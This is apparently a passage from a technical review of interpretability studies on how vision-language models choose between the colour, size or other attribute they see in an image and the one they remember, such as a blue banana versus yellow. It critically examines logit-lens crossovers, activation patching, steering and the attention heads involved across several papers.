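The same vector has to produce "blue" for a recoloured strawberry and "purple" for a recoloured basketball. It is an average over hundreds of objects and can't contain the right colour for each one, so the model must get the colour from the individual image. This is good causal evidence that the visible colour was available in nearly all the cases where the model had named the remembered one. Those answers were not necessarily mistakes, however, since the remembered colour is right for most strawberries.

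Steering towards memory was less successful. An earlier version of the paper reports success rates of 46% to 57% in this direction, compared with 92.5% for steering towards the picture (99.3% in the later version). Both interventions use the same vector with opposite signs, so the gap reflects how the models respond to it, as well as differences in the layers and inputs. The gap fits other evidence that models follow the picture more readily than memory.

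Steering towards the picture worked best at layers 16 to 19 in LLaVA-NeXT, 18 to 21 in Qwen2-VL and 17 to 20 in Janus-Pro. It also increased the models' attention to the image more than rewording the question did. Replacing "most" with "this" in the question raised LLaVA-NeXT's attention to the image by at most 13.1%, while steering raised it by up to 40.0%. The corresponding figures were 12.8% and 21.8% in Qwen2-VL, and 11.7% and 19.5% in Janus-Pro. Steering therefore shows what can change the answer, but it may exaggerate how a model normally responds to the question. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) also shifted answers on these colour images, by intervening directly on attention heads.

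### When the visual answer takes the lead

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied the rarer mistake, in which a model answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana. They wanted to know whether the model fails to detect the blue, which they call perceptual blindness, or detects it but still answers "yellow", which they call arbitration failure.

They applied the logit lens to the last token in ten models with the question "What color is the banana?". For each answer, they used the highest logit among several written forms of the colour, such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE", with and without a preceding space. If $\mathcal{T}_v$ contains the forms of the visual answer and $\mathcal{T}_p$ those of the prior answer, the two scores at layer $l$ are

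$$v^l = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}_v} \mathrm{logit}^l(t), \qquad p^l = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}_p} \mathrm{logit}^l(t)$$

The crossover is roughly the first layer at which $v^l$ exceeds $p^l$ and still does in the next layer. Counting several forms of the answer matters because models write it differently. In BLIP-2, the visual answer's average rank in the vocabulary was 170 when counting a single form and 2.8 when counting all of them.

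| Model | Layers | Average crossover | Crossover as share of depth | Visual answer ahead at final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 30 | 10.8 | 36% | 91% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32 | 12.7 | 40% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 13.5 | 42% | 91% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 28 | 16.8 | 60% | 96% |
| BLIP-2 | 32 | 19.9 | 62% | 92% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | 21.2 | 66% | 58% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 19.8 | 71% | 75% |
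| InternVL2-26B | 48 | 17.7 | 37% | 87% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 20.6 | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 80 | 45.6 | 57% | 96% |

An early crossover doesn't guarantee that the visual answer ends up ahead. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B have crossovers at similar depths, but the visual answer ended up ahead on 96% of the images in one model and 58% in the other.

The researchers also conclude that the crossover happens earlier in larger models. Measured as a share of depth, this is true of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, but in LLaVA-1.5 the crossover came later in the larger model, at 52% of the depth in the 13B model compared with 42% in the 7B. In both LLaVA models, the visual answer ended up ahead of the remembered one on 91% of the images.

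To check whether the wording of the question affected the results, they compared eight versions on 100 images. In the three smaller models, rewording the question left the leading answer unchanged in 93.9% of comparisons on average. InternVL2-26B was more sensitive. Its visual answer finished ahead on more than 76% of the images with six of the wordings, but on only 55% to 57% with the other two, "Can you tell me the color of the banana?" and "Describe the color of the banana in the image".

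### Do wrong answers have weaker colour information?

If models answer "yellow" because they have not detected the blue, they should encode the blue more weakly in those cases. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first ran each model on the recoloured and the ordinary version of an image and measured the distance between the internal vectors:

$$d^l = \left\lVert h_{\text{recoloured}}^l - h_{\text{ordinary}}^l \right\rVert_2$$

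A larger distance means the colour change had a larger effect on the model's internal state. At three quarters of the way to the crossover, the average distance for images where the visual answer won ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for images where the prior answer won across the ten models. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in six models. In three of the other four, the distance was larger when the prior answer won, which is the opposite of what perceptual blindness would produce.

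They also trained linear probes to detect the visual attribute. A tenth of the way through the layers, the probes reached a ROC-AUC of at least 0.86 in all seven smaller models, and by the middle layers they were almost perfect. At that early layer, the probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between images where the visual answer won and images where it lost.

In these results, the models encode the colour about equally well whether their answer follows the picture or memory, so the failures must arise later, when the model weighs the encoded colour against the remembered one. Li and colleagues, who also redrew images from image tokens, draw a similar distinction. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, measures how far models follow the picture instead of memory, with colour as one of its five dimensions.

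The argument is plausible for this dataset, but neither measurement isolates the colour. The distance reflects every effect of the edit, and may include large differences unrelated to which colour word the model will choose. The probes are more specific, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that training them on specific attribute labels would better test whether the models encode the attribute itself or something correlated with it. For example, a probe might detect that an animal's colour is unnaturally vivid without identifying the colour.

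The distances in LLaVA-1.5-7B are also an exception. They averaged 32.0 when the visual answer won and 26.8 when the prior answer won. This difference has the strongest statistical support of the ten (p = 0.002), and it is in the direction expected if perception was weaker when the prior answer won.

The colour in these images is easy to perceive because each image shows one large object in a single new colour on a white background. A model that nearly always registers the colour in such an image might still miss the colour of a small object in a crowded scene. The results of Veikherman and colleagues are more relevant to ordinary photographs. They found evidence of the correct attribute in most wrong answers, but not all.

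### A lead in the logits is not an answer

The comparison between successes and failures has a larger problem, because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted an image as a success if the visual answer had the higher logit at the end of the prompt, regardless of what the model went on to answer. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the visual answer ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at that point, so these models were usually about to write something other than the colour. They may have been starting a sentence such as "The banana is blue". When two colour words rank that low, the higher one need not be the colour the model goes on to name.

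In the same paper, the researchers also recorded the accuracy of three models on 293 of the recoloured images before testing a way to improve the models. In the patching experiment, the share of the 100 images on which the model had named the visible colour equals the overall flip rate divided by the flip rate among images with a visual answer.

| Model | Visual answer ahead in the logits | Accuracy on 293 images | Visible colour named on 100 images |
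|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91% | 86.0% | about 83% |
| InternVL2-8B | 58% | 83.6% | about 80% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75% | 88.4% | about 88% |

The last two columns agree with each other but not with the first. InternVL2 seems by far the weakest of the three in the logits, but its answers are nearly as accurate as the others'.

The prior answer had the higher logit in InternVL2 on 212 of 493 images (43%), but the model answered only about 16% of the 293 images wrongly. If the two sets of images are similar, the model answered more than 60% of the images counted as failures correctly. That would explain why the colour information in this group was as strong as in the successes.

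LLaVA-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. It got 14% of the images wrong, although the prior answer was ahead on only 33 of them (7%). So the visual answer was probably ahead in at least half of its errors. In those cases the model may have named a third colour, perhaps a similar hue, which would mean the remembered colour did not override the visible one.

A better test would compare only images where the model wrote "yellow" with images where it wrote "blue". Most of these models would make few such errors, so the test would need more images or objects with stronger typical colours.

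### What seven models can show

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the seven smaller models with one another. A model's success rate correlated strongly with the average gap between the visual and prior logits at the final layer (Spearman's ρ = 0.847), but only weakly with the average distance between its internal vectors for the two images (ρ = 0.198). They take this as further evidence that success depends on how a model weighs the colour rather than how strongly it encodes it.

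The strong correlation follows almost directly from the definitions. The success rate is the share of images with a positive gap, so a model with a larger average gap will normally have a higher success rate, whatever causes its failures.

The weak correlation of 0.198 is also uninformative because, with only seven models, its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.8, which includes strong relationships in both directions. Distances are also hard to compare across models because their vectors have different scales. The average distance was 178.6 in Janus-Pro and 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT, but this gap may reflect scale rather than how strongly each model encodes colour.

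Their comparison of individual images is better. Across 3,451 combinations of model and image, encoding strength predicted success barely better than chance (ROC-AUC 0.528). However, this analysis uses the same logit-based definition of success.

### What swapping the image tokens adds

When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced every token's state near the crossover, 60% to 84% of answers flipped from the visible colour to the remembered one, but this swap can't show where the model makes the decision because it would work about as well at any layer. They also stress that none of the 900 patched runs changed in the other direction. That result was almost guaranteed, because the model would have had to call a yellow banana blue.

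In the partial swaps, swapping the image tokens flipped 51% to 84% of answers, while swapping the text tokens flipped at most 2%. The crossover in the logit lens therefore can't be the point where the model has finished taking information from the image.

The image tokens reproduced 70% of the full effect in Qwen2-VL-7B, 81% in InternVL2-8B, and 97% or more in the other seven models. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that text tokens hold part of the visual information in some smaller models but not in larger ones. The choice of layer may also explain the difference. Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B had the latest crossovers, so the researchers patched them later in the network, where more of the colour information may have reached the text tokens. Patching every model at the same set of depths would separate the two explanations.

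This experiment mostly changes correct answers into incorrect ones, so it can't establish why models fail. It shows that models use the colour in the image tokens when they answer "blue", but not that the same information was usable when they answered "yellow".

### Sampling several answers

A different kind of evidence comes from asking the same question repeatedly. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tested three models on images that contradict common sense. It reports that sampling eight answers instead of one raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 percentage points. The paper also measures how often all of the sampled answers follow prior knowledge:

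$$\text{prior-lock@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{p}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers sampled for an image, $p$ is how many of them give the prior answer, and $k$ is the size of the group drawn from the $n$ answers. Going from one answer to eight reduced this measure by 14 to 18 points. The paper concludes that the models can access the visual evidence but that language priors suppress it.

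Both changes are partly automatic, because more attempts cannot lower the chance that at least one answer is correct or raise the chance that every answer follows the prior. Suppose nine out of ten sampled answers for a blue banana are "yellow" and one is "blue". The prior-lock score is 0.9 for one answer and 0.2 for eight, whether the "blue" came from the image or from a guess. To rule out guessing, researchers could repeat the sampling with the object covered and check how much less often the correct answer appears.

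### Steering the image evidence

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to make three models follow the picture more often. They developed two kinds of steering using 200 recoloured images and their ordinary counterparts, then tested both on the remaining 293 recoloured images.

For linear steering, they averaged each run's vectors over all token positions and computed the mean difference between recoloured and ordinary images:

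$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{recoloured}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

They then added $\alpha d$ to every token in one layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This vector comes from changing the image, whereas Golovanevsky and colleagues got theirs by changing the question.

Their other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. Its encoder turns the average vector $\bar{h}$ into feature strengths $z$, and its decoder turns them back into a vector. The researchers picked the 50 features that best distinguished recoloured images and the 50 that best distinguished ordinary ones. They raised the first group and lowered the second to get new strengths $z'$, then added only the resulting change to each token:

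$$h_t' = h_t + \mathrm{decode}(z') - \mathrm{decode}(z)$$

In early tests, replacing the vectors with the sparse autoencoder's decoder output reduced accuracy by 2% to 5%, because the autoencoder loses some information.

| Model | Accuracy before | Linear steering | Images corrected / made wrong | Autoencoder steering | Images corrected / made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | +1.4 points, layer 12 | 6 / 2 | +2.0 points, layer 4 | 6 / 0 |
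| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | +3.4 points, layer 3 | 16 / 6 | +3.8 points, layer 3 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | +3.4 points, layer 6 | 11 / 1 | +2.0 points, layer 3 | 8 / 2 |

These gains amount to 4 to 11 more correct answers out of 293. They are also the best results from five layers and several strengths per model, so they would probably be somewhat smaller on new images.

Steering mostly worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, linear steering gained 3.4 points in layer 3 and 2.4 points in layers 6 and 13. It gained nothing in layer 19 and only 0.3 points in layer 26, although the average crossover lies between those two layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the crossover to see where the decision becomes visible, but shouldn't use it to choose where to change the decision.

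This makes sense for an intervention on image evidence, because changing the image tokens in the early layers can still affect all the information that later passes from them to the text tokens. By layer 26, most of the image information needed for the answer may already have reached the text tokens.

But strengthening the visual signal in early layers would also help if some images had produced only a weak signal for blue. The gains therefore don't show that the models had registered the colour properly and failed only when weighing it against the remembered colour.

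The steering may not strengthen the colour of the individual object. The same vector is added in every run, whether the banana is blue or the dog is pink. Since Visual CounterFact turns many black, white and grey objects into vivid ones and never does the reverse, the average difference may partly represent vivid colour in general. Steering the models on ordinary photographs would test this. If the models then called white dogs pink or yellow, the vector would be adding a preference for certain colours rather than making the models rely more on the image.

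Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that linear steering had no effect when they changed only the last token, whereas Golovanevsky and colleagues changed nearly all answers by steering only that token. Much of this difference comes from how the vectors were made. A vector made by changing the image carries a general signal about colour, so it has to be added where the model processes the image. A vector made by changing the question affects which source the model uses, and the model applies that choice at the last token. If a model has registered the blue but answers "yellow", steering the last token with a question-based vector in the middle or later layers addresses the problem more directly. Only an earlier change to the image tokens could help a model with weak evidence of blue.

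## The attention heads that decide between seen and remembered colour

Steering the last token changes the whole vector at that position, so it doesn't reveal which attention heads determine whether a model calls a blue strawberry "blue" or "red". In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues looked for these heads using sentences whose usual ending conflicts with a picture. For example, "The wolf is howling at the" normally ends with "moon", but the picture shows a wolf howling at the sun.

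The pictures came from WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 images that violate common sense. For each one, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence, a list of endings that fit common knowledge and a list of endings that fit the picture. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the remembered ending, "moon", a probability of 78% without the image. With the image, "moon" fell to 17% and the visual ending, "sun", had 26%. The researchers removed examples where the visual ending already scored higher than the remembered one without the image, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma-3-12B. In LLaVA-NeXT, the remembered ending still had the higher logit in 27% of the remaining examples when the image was included.

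### Heads that favour the picture or memory

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last token and counted how often the remembered ending had a higher logit than the visual one. They selected the 20 heads that most consistently favoured memory and the 20 that most consistently favoured the picture. The remembered ending had the higher logit in about 85% of examples for the memory heads and 15% for the picture heads.

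Both groups of heads were mostly in the final layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture heads placed 61% of their attention on the image, compared with 29% for the memory heads and 22% for the average head. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern. Across whole sublayers, attention tended to favour the visual ending and MLPs the remembered one, which fits earlier evidence that language models store facts mainly in MLP sublayers.

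To test whether the heads affect the answer, the researchers rescaled their attention at the last token:

$$A_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{image}} \quad \text{(picture heads)}, \qquad A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,A_{\text{text}} \quad \text{(memory heads)}$$

Positive values of $\lambda$, which favour memory, raised the share of examples in which the remembered ending was ahead from 27% to as much as 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% to 83% in Gemma 3. Negative values, which favour the picture, lowered it to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. Applying the same change to 100 random heads had little effect.

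These results show that the selected heads can influence the competition, but the intervention is strong. At $\lambda = 3$, the highest value used, it multiplies the image attention of the picture heads by −2, although attention weights are normally never negative. A head that usually adds support for "sun" now subtracts twice that amount. At this setting, the average rank of the remembered word in LLaVA-NeXT's vocabulary also worsened from 3 to 31, so "moon" may beat "sun" when the model is about to write neither word.

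The picture heads also attend to the parts of the image that conflict with common sense. In an image of a rainbow-coloured bearskin hat, they attended to the hat. On 20 images where the researchers had outlined the unusual object, the median ratio of attention per object patch to attention per background patch was 4.41 in Gemma 3 and 2.05 in LLaVA-NeXT, compared with close to 1 for random heads.

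The researchers then set the image tokens that these heads attended to most to zero. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing 10% to 30% of the patches sharply increased the share of examples where the remembered ending was ahead, and this share levelled off at around 80%. Removing random patches made little difference. This is good evidence that the conflicting information is in those patches. It doesn't show that the picture heads carry that information to the answer, because removing a patch makes it unavailable to every head.

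### Do these heads only matter in a conflict?

Ortu and colleagues argue that the picture heads resolve conflicts rather than process images in general. They blocked the heads' attention from the last token to the image while the models answered 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object was present. Accuracy stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma 3, but removing the whole image reduced it to 50%.

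However, a yes/no question already names the object, so the model may not need these heads at the last token even if they regularly fetch visual details. A better control would be an open question with no conflict between seen and remembered colour, such as "What colour is the dog?" for a picture of a brown dog. If blocking the heads prevented the model from answering "brown", they would be part of how it ordinarily retrieves visual information.

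The researchers repeated the search on Visual CounterFact with the prompt "The color of the [object] is". Of the 20 picture heads, 13 were the same as before in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma 3. Ten of the 20 memory heads were also the same. Two random sets of 20 from LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 heads on average. Many of these heads therefore contribute to both colour answers and other conflicts.

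### When a caption contradicts the image

A model may also have to choose between two sources in its input. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions and asked models about one or the other. In one of their five datasets, the image and caption disagreed about a bird's main colour. A prompt might contain a photograph of a blue bird, the caption "This is a red bird", and a question with five answer options about the colour in one of the two sources.

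Conflicting input reduced accuracy in almost all cases, but the models made different errors. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report what the image showed even when the question asked about the caption, while LLaVA-1.5 often reported the caption's colour when asked about the bird in the photograph.

To find the heads involved, Hua and colleagues multiplied each head's output at the last token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by values from −10 to 10. They used 100 conflicting pairs from Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects, and asked the model about each source. They describe two types of head. Amplifying a router head makes the model more likely to report whichever source the question asks for, while amplifying a promotion head makes it favour one source regardless of the question. The table gives accuracy after they amplified one head of each type tenfold.

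| Head amplified | Objects, asked about image | Objects, asked about caption | Bird colours, asked about image | Bird colours, asked about caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| Router (layer 11, head 14) | 95.2% | 92.3% | 60.8% | 73.2% |
| Image promotion (layer 19, head 26) | 96.3% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 43.5% |
| Caption promotion (layer 13, head 26) | 73.5% | 96.3% | 40.3% | 95.6% |

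The promotion heads had the same effect on bird colours as on the objects used to find these heads, but the router head did not. It barely helped on questions about the image, and accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points on questions about the caption. The researchers suggest that this is because Qwen2.5-VL is not very good at naming the birds' colours. For colour, there is therefore better evidence for heads that favour one source than for a head that selects the source the question asks about.

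The model may use different heads to choose between an image and a caption than to choose between an image and memory. The false caption puts the word "red" in the prompt, where a head can copy it, whereas the usual colour of a strawberry has to come from the model's parameters. None of the three heads in the table is among the 29 that Lietzow and colleagues identified in the same model when they studied conflicts with memory.

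### Changing the question but not the strawberry

To find the components that determine whether a model answers from the picture or from memory, Lietzow and colleagues extended their last-token swaps between two questions about the same blue strawberry, one about its colour "here" and one about the colour a strawberry "usually" has. They patched individual attention heads and MLP sublayers, as well as the residual stream, in five models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and PaliGemma 3B and 10B.

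Each head received two restoration scores. One measures how far its output from the "here" run moves the "usually" run towards the visible colour. The other measures how far the opposite swap moves the answer towards the remembered colour. If $r_h$ contains the two average scores for head $h$, and $\bar{r}$ is the mean over all heads, the researchers computed

$$s_h = u \cdot (r_h - \bar{r})$$

where $u$ is the direction in which the heads' scores vary most, known as the first principal component. Heads with $s_h$ more than two standard deviations above zero are promoting heads, because patching them moves the answer towards the run that the patch came from. Heads more than two standard deviations below zero are suppressing heads, which move it the other way.

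This procedure selected 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads in each model, mostly in the second half of the network. The researchers describe the mechanism as sparse, but the percentage is weak evidence for this because it depends on the cutoff. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 4.6% of heads would fall outside these limits in any model. The effect of removing the selected heads is better evidence.

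The selection was at least stable. When the researchers repeated it on four fifths of the examples at a time, they got exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 runs. In the other six, the heads that changed were close to the cutoff.

### Removing the promoting heads

The next table shows how often removing all the promoting heads changed an answer. "Remembered answers" are correct answers to the "usually" question, and "visible answers" are correct answers to the "here" question.

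| Model | Images analysed | Promoting heads | Remembered answers changed | Visible answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, models that had correctly answered "red" to the "usually" question mostly answered "blue". They could still name the visible colour when asked for it, so the damage was specific to remembered answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models give the visible colour by default and need a small set of heads to give the remembered one instead.

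The effect of removing a single head varied widely between models. In PaliGemma 3B, removing head 7 in layer 15 changed 58.7% of remembered answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the most important head changed only 9.4%. Of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed, 85.5% could not be changed by removing any single head.

A single promoting head can disrupt a remembered answer but almost never creates one. Copying a head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed between 26.9% and 74.0% of answers. Copying it from the "usually" run into the "here" run, which tests whether the head can produce the remembered colour, changed at most 2.6%. The researchers also call the promoting heads sufficient for remembered answers, but these results don't support that claim for individual heads.

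MLP sublayers mattered less than attention heads in most models. Removing the promoting MLPs changed 74.0% of remembered answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 28.8% in the 7B version. The other three models had no promoting MLPs. The researchers suggest that MLPs strengthen the remembered colour after the heads have selected it. But in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing three MLPs had almost as much effect as removing the nine heads, so the MLPs in that model may do more than strengthen the heads' selection.

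### Routing heads and writing heads

To find out what each selected head does, Lietzow and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference between the head's outputs in the two runs. For a few heads in late layers, the visible colour was among the top 20 words in more than 80% of examples. They call these writing heads because their output directly favours a colour word.

For most of the other selected heads, the colour almost never appeared in the top 20. The researchers call these routing heads and propose that they control what information later components use. For example, a routing head might signal that the question is about strawberries in general, and a later head would use that signal to write "red" instead of "blue".

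The important head in PaliGemma 3B is probably a routing head, because it is the earliest of that model's promoting heads and the early ones did not write colour words. But the evidence for routing is mostly indirect, since the logit lens can fail to show a colour that is present in earlier layers. Path patching could test the explanation by passing a routing head's changed output only to the writing heads and checking whether the answer still changes.

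Ortu and colleagues selected heads by the words their outputs favour. This method finds writing heads but would miss a routing head whose output doesn't resemble either answer.

The heads select information differently in the three model families. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads placed on average 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image for the "here" question than for the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, they placed 50% to 90% of their attention on the image for both questions. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma's heads read from similar places for the two questions but retrieve different information.

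This may be possible because PaliGemma, unlike LLaVA, lets image and question tokens attend to each other in both directions. Its image tokens can therefore hold different information depending on the question, so a head could read from the same patches in both runs and still copy something different.

### Is the visible colour really the default?

Without the promoting heads, the models answer with the visible colour, so in that sense it is the default. But remembered answers may also be easier to disrupt in general. The models often name the visible colour even when asked for the usual one, so when they do give the remembered colour, it may be only slightly ahead of the visible colour.

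The results for the suppressing heads are consistent with this. Removing them changed up to 19.2% of remembered answers but never more than 0.9% of visible answers, even though these heads had pushed against the patched answer. The promoting heads matter more, because removing them changed at least 68.4% of remembered answers. Still, some of the asymmetry may reflect how close the two colours were before the intervention. Comparing changes in the logit difference, rather than counts of changed answers, would help separate the two effects.

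The way the researchers found the heads is a larger problem. Only the question changed between the two runs, so patching was likely to find heads that respond to the word "usually" and could miss heads that read the blue from the image in both runs. If it did miss them, removing the selected heads would leave the visible answer intact partly because patching had not selected the heads that produce it.

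Lietzow and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, keeping the question fixed and switching the image between the ordinary and the recoloured strawberry. This comparison is more likely to select heads that carry the visible colour. They then removed the new promoting heads.

| Model | Remembered answers changed | Visible answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
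| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

In three of the five models, the asymmetry was reversed, and removing these heads damaged visible answers more than remembered ones. Visible answers therefore also depend on particular heads, especially in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-NeXT.

At most 40.6% of visible answers changed, well below the 68% to 96% of remembered answers that changed in the main experiment. This suggests that visible answers are harder to change, perhaps because more heads can supply the colour. The results fit this redundancy at least as well as they fit a special default route.

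They also report that 61% of the heads selected by changing the image were also selected by changing the question, and interpret this as evidence that the two mechanisms overlap. The overlap probably excludes at least one important head, head 5 in layer 26 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Removing that head alone changed 41.1% of remembered answers in the main analysis, but removing all the promoting heads from the image comparison changed only 1.4%.

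The analysis used only images on which a model had answered both questions correctly, which was 16% of the 467 images for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 45% for the 7B version. So the results explain how models produce the remembered colour when they succeed. They don't show whether the promoting heads fail when a model wrongly answers "blue" to the "usually" question, or whether the same heads cause a model to call a blue banana yellow.

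### Testing the heads on other conflicts

To test whether the heads are specific to colour, Lietzow and colleagues wrote new questions for 42 WHOOPS! images. One image shows a snowplow clearing sand, so the correct answer is "sand" for the question about what this snowplow is clearing and "snow" for the question about what snowplows generally clear. They kept the images for which a model answered the two questions differently and repeated the entire analysis.

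| Model | Images | Earlier promoting heads found again | Remembered answers changed | Visible answers changed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26 | 8 of 9 | 57.7% | 11.5% | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33 | 19 of 21 | 48.5% | 6.1% | 0.001 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 21 | 20 of 24 | 38.1% | 14.3% | 0.227 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 17 | 7 of 8 | 58.8% | 11.8% | 0.039 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 27 | 12 of 12 | 59.3% | 3.7% | <0.001 |

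The method found most of the same heads, which is strong evidence that they do more than write colour words. Removing the promoting heads again affected remembered answers more than visible ones in every model, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five. In the fifth, LLaVA-NeXT, the difference was eight changed answers against three, too few to rule out chance.

The percentages are uncertain because the samples are small. The researchers also used the same WHOOPS! images to choose which heads to remove and to test the effect of removing them. Removing the heads found on the recoloured objects would have been a stricter test of whether the mechanism carries over.

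This experiment also changes the question while keeping the image fixed, so it can't settle whether the heads resolve a conflict or mainly respond to words such as "usually" and "generally". Lietzow and colleagues propose a design that varies both the question and the image. For strawberries, it would have four conditions:

| | Red strawberry | Blue strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| "Here" | both sources support "red" | the image supports the correct answer, "blue" |
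| "Usually" | both sources support "red" | memory supports the correct answer, "red" |

Let $c(q, v)$ be a head's contribution to the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", given question $q$ and image $v$. One way to measure whether the head does something extra in a conflict is

$$I = \left[c(\text{usually}, \text{blue}) - c(\text{here}, \text{blue})\right] - \left[c(\text{usually}, \text{red}) - c(\text{here}, \text{red})\right]$$

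If the word "usually" raises the head's contribution to the remembered answer by 1 for both strawberries, $I$ is 0, and the head is responding to the wording alone. If it raises the contribution by 3 for the blue strawberry and by 1 for the red one, $I$ is 2. The word then has a larger effect when the picture contradicts the remembered answer, as we would expect of a head that resolves conflicts.

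### Why patching the last token gives different results

Lietzow and colleagues changed most answers by replacing the last token's residual stream. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues made the same kind of replacement, only 0% to 1% of answers flipped.

In their main experiment, Lietzow and colleagues changed the question, so the patched vector only had to indicate which source to use. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed the image instead, so the patched vector had to carry "yellow" from the ordinary banana, and the last token had to retain it until the model answered.

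That is difficult in the middle layers, because later heads can still read "blue" from the unpatched image tokens. If the model has not yet moved the colour to the last token, the patch also contains little information about it.

In LLaVA-NeXT, which both teams studied, the effect of patching depends heavily on its direction and layer. When Lietzow and colleagues swapped the questions, patches towards the visible colour first changed half the answers at layer 12 of 32, while patches towards the remembered colour did so only at layer 31. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched towards the remembered colour at about layer 13, near the model's average crossover.

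The closest evidence on the effect of depth comes from the experiment in which Lietzow and colleagues changed the image and kept the question fixed. Patching the last token did restore the answer, but most of the effect appeared over a span of 7 to 16 layers that began 52% to 76% of the way through the network. The average crossovers in the other study were at 36% to 71% of the depth, so its patches may have come too early in several models.

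Even in Qwen2-VL-7B, where the crossover is relatively late, at around layer 20 of 28, it seems to come before the last token carries the colour. Cui and colleagues found that replacing the last token in this model transferred the colour from the second image only from layer 23 onwards. Their task used coloured squares, so the exact layer may differ for recoloured objects.

The explanation that later layers read the colour again from unchanged image tokens is an inference that none of these experiments tests directly. Researchers could test it by repeating the last-token patch at the crossover and blocking the last token from attending to the image and question tokens in all later layers. If the answer then changed to "yellow", the colour must already have been in the patched vector, and the unpatched tokens must normally overwrite it. If the model gave neither colour, the last token probably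 did not yet contain the answer at that layer.

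## Size, count, shape and relations compared with colour

Most of the evidence so far concerns colour, which may be an unusually easy attribute. A single image patch on a dog can hold enough information for the answer "brown", so an attention head only has to read from the right place. Shape depends on an outline that crosses many patches. To decide which of two objects is bigger, or whether one is left of the other, a model has to compare them. To count a dog's legs, it has to distinguish them and add them up. A model might reuse the steps that find the object and bring information to the last token, but it would still have to do the comparing or counting. The vision encoder may do some of this, since it mixes information between patches.

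### Size and colour in the same models

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues repeated their crossover analysis for size, using 727 Visual CounterFact images that reverse the usual size relationship between two objects. The table compares the seven smaller models on colour and size.

| Model | Crossover, colour | Crossover, size | Visual answer ahead at final layer, colour | Visual answer ahead at final layer, size |
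|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 36% | 49% | 91% | 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 40% | 47% | 82% | 64% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60% | 61% | 96% | 92% |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 70% | 92% | 58% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 55% | 58% | 76% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 64% | 75% | 85% |

On average, the visual answer overtakes the remembered one at 57% of the model's depth for size and 54% for colour. The order in which the models cross over also differs between the two attributes. InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL have the latest crossovers for colour, but both cross over earlier for size. The researchers suggest that each attribute has its own pathway.

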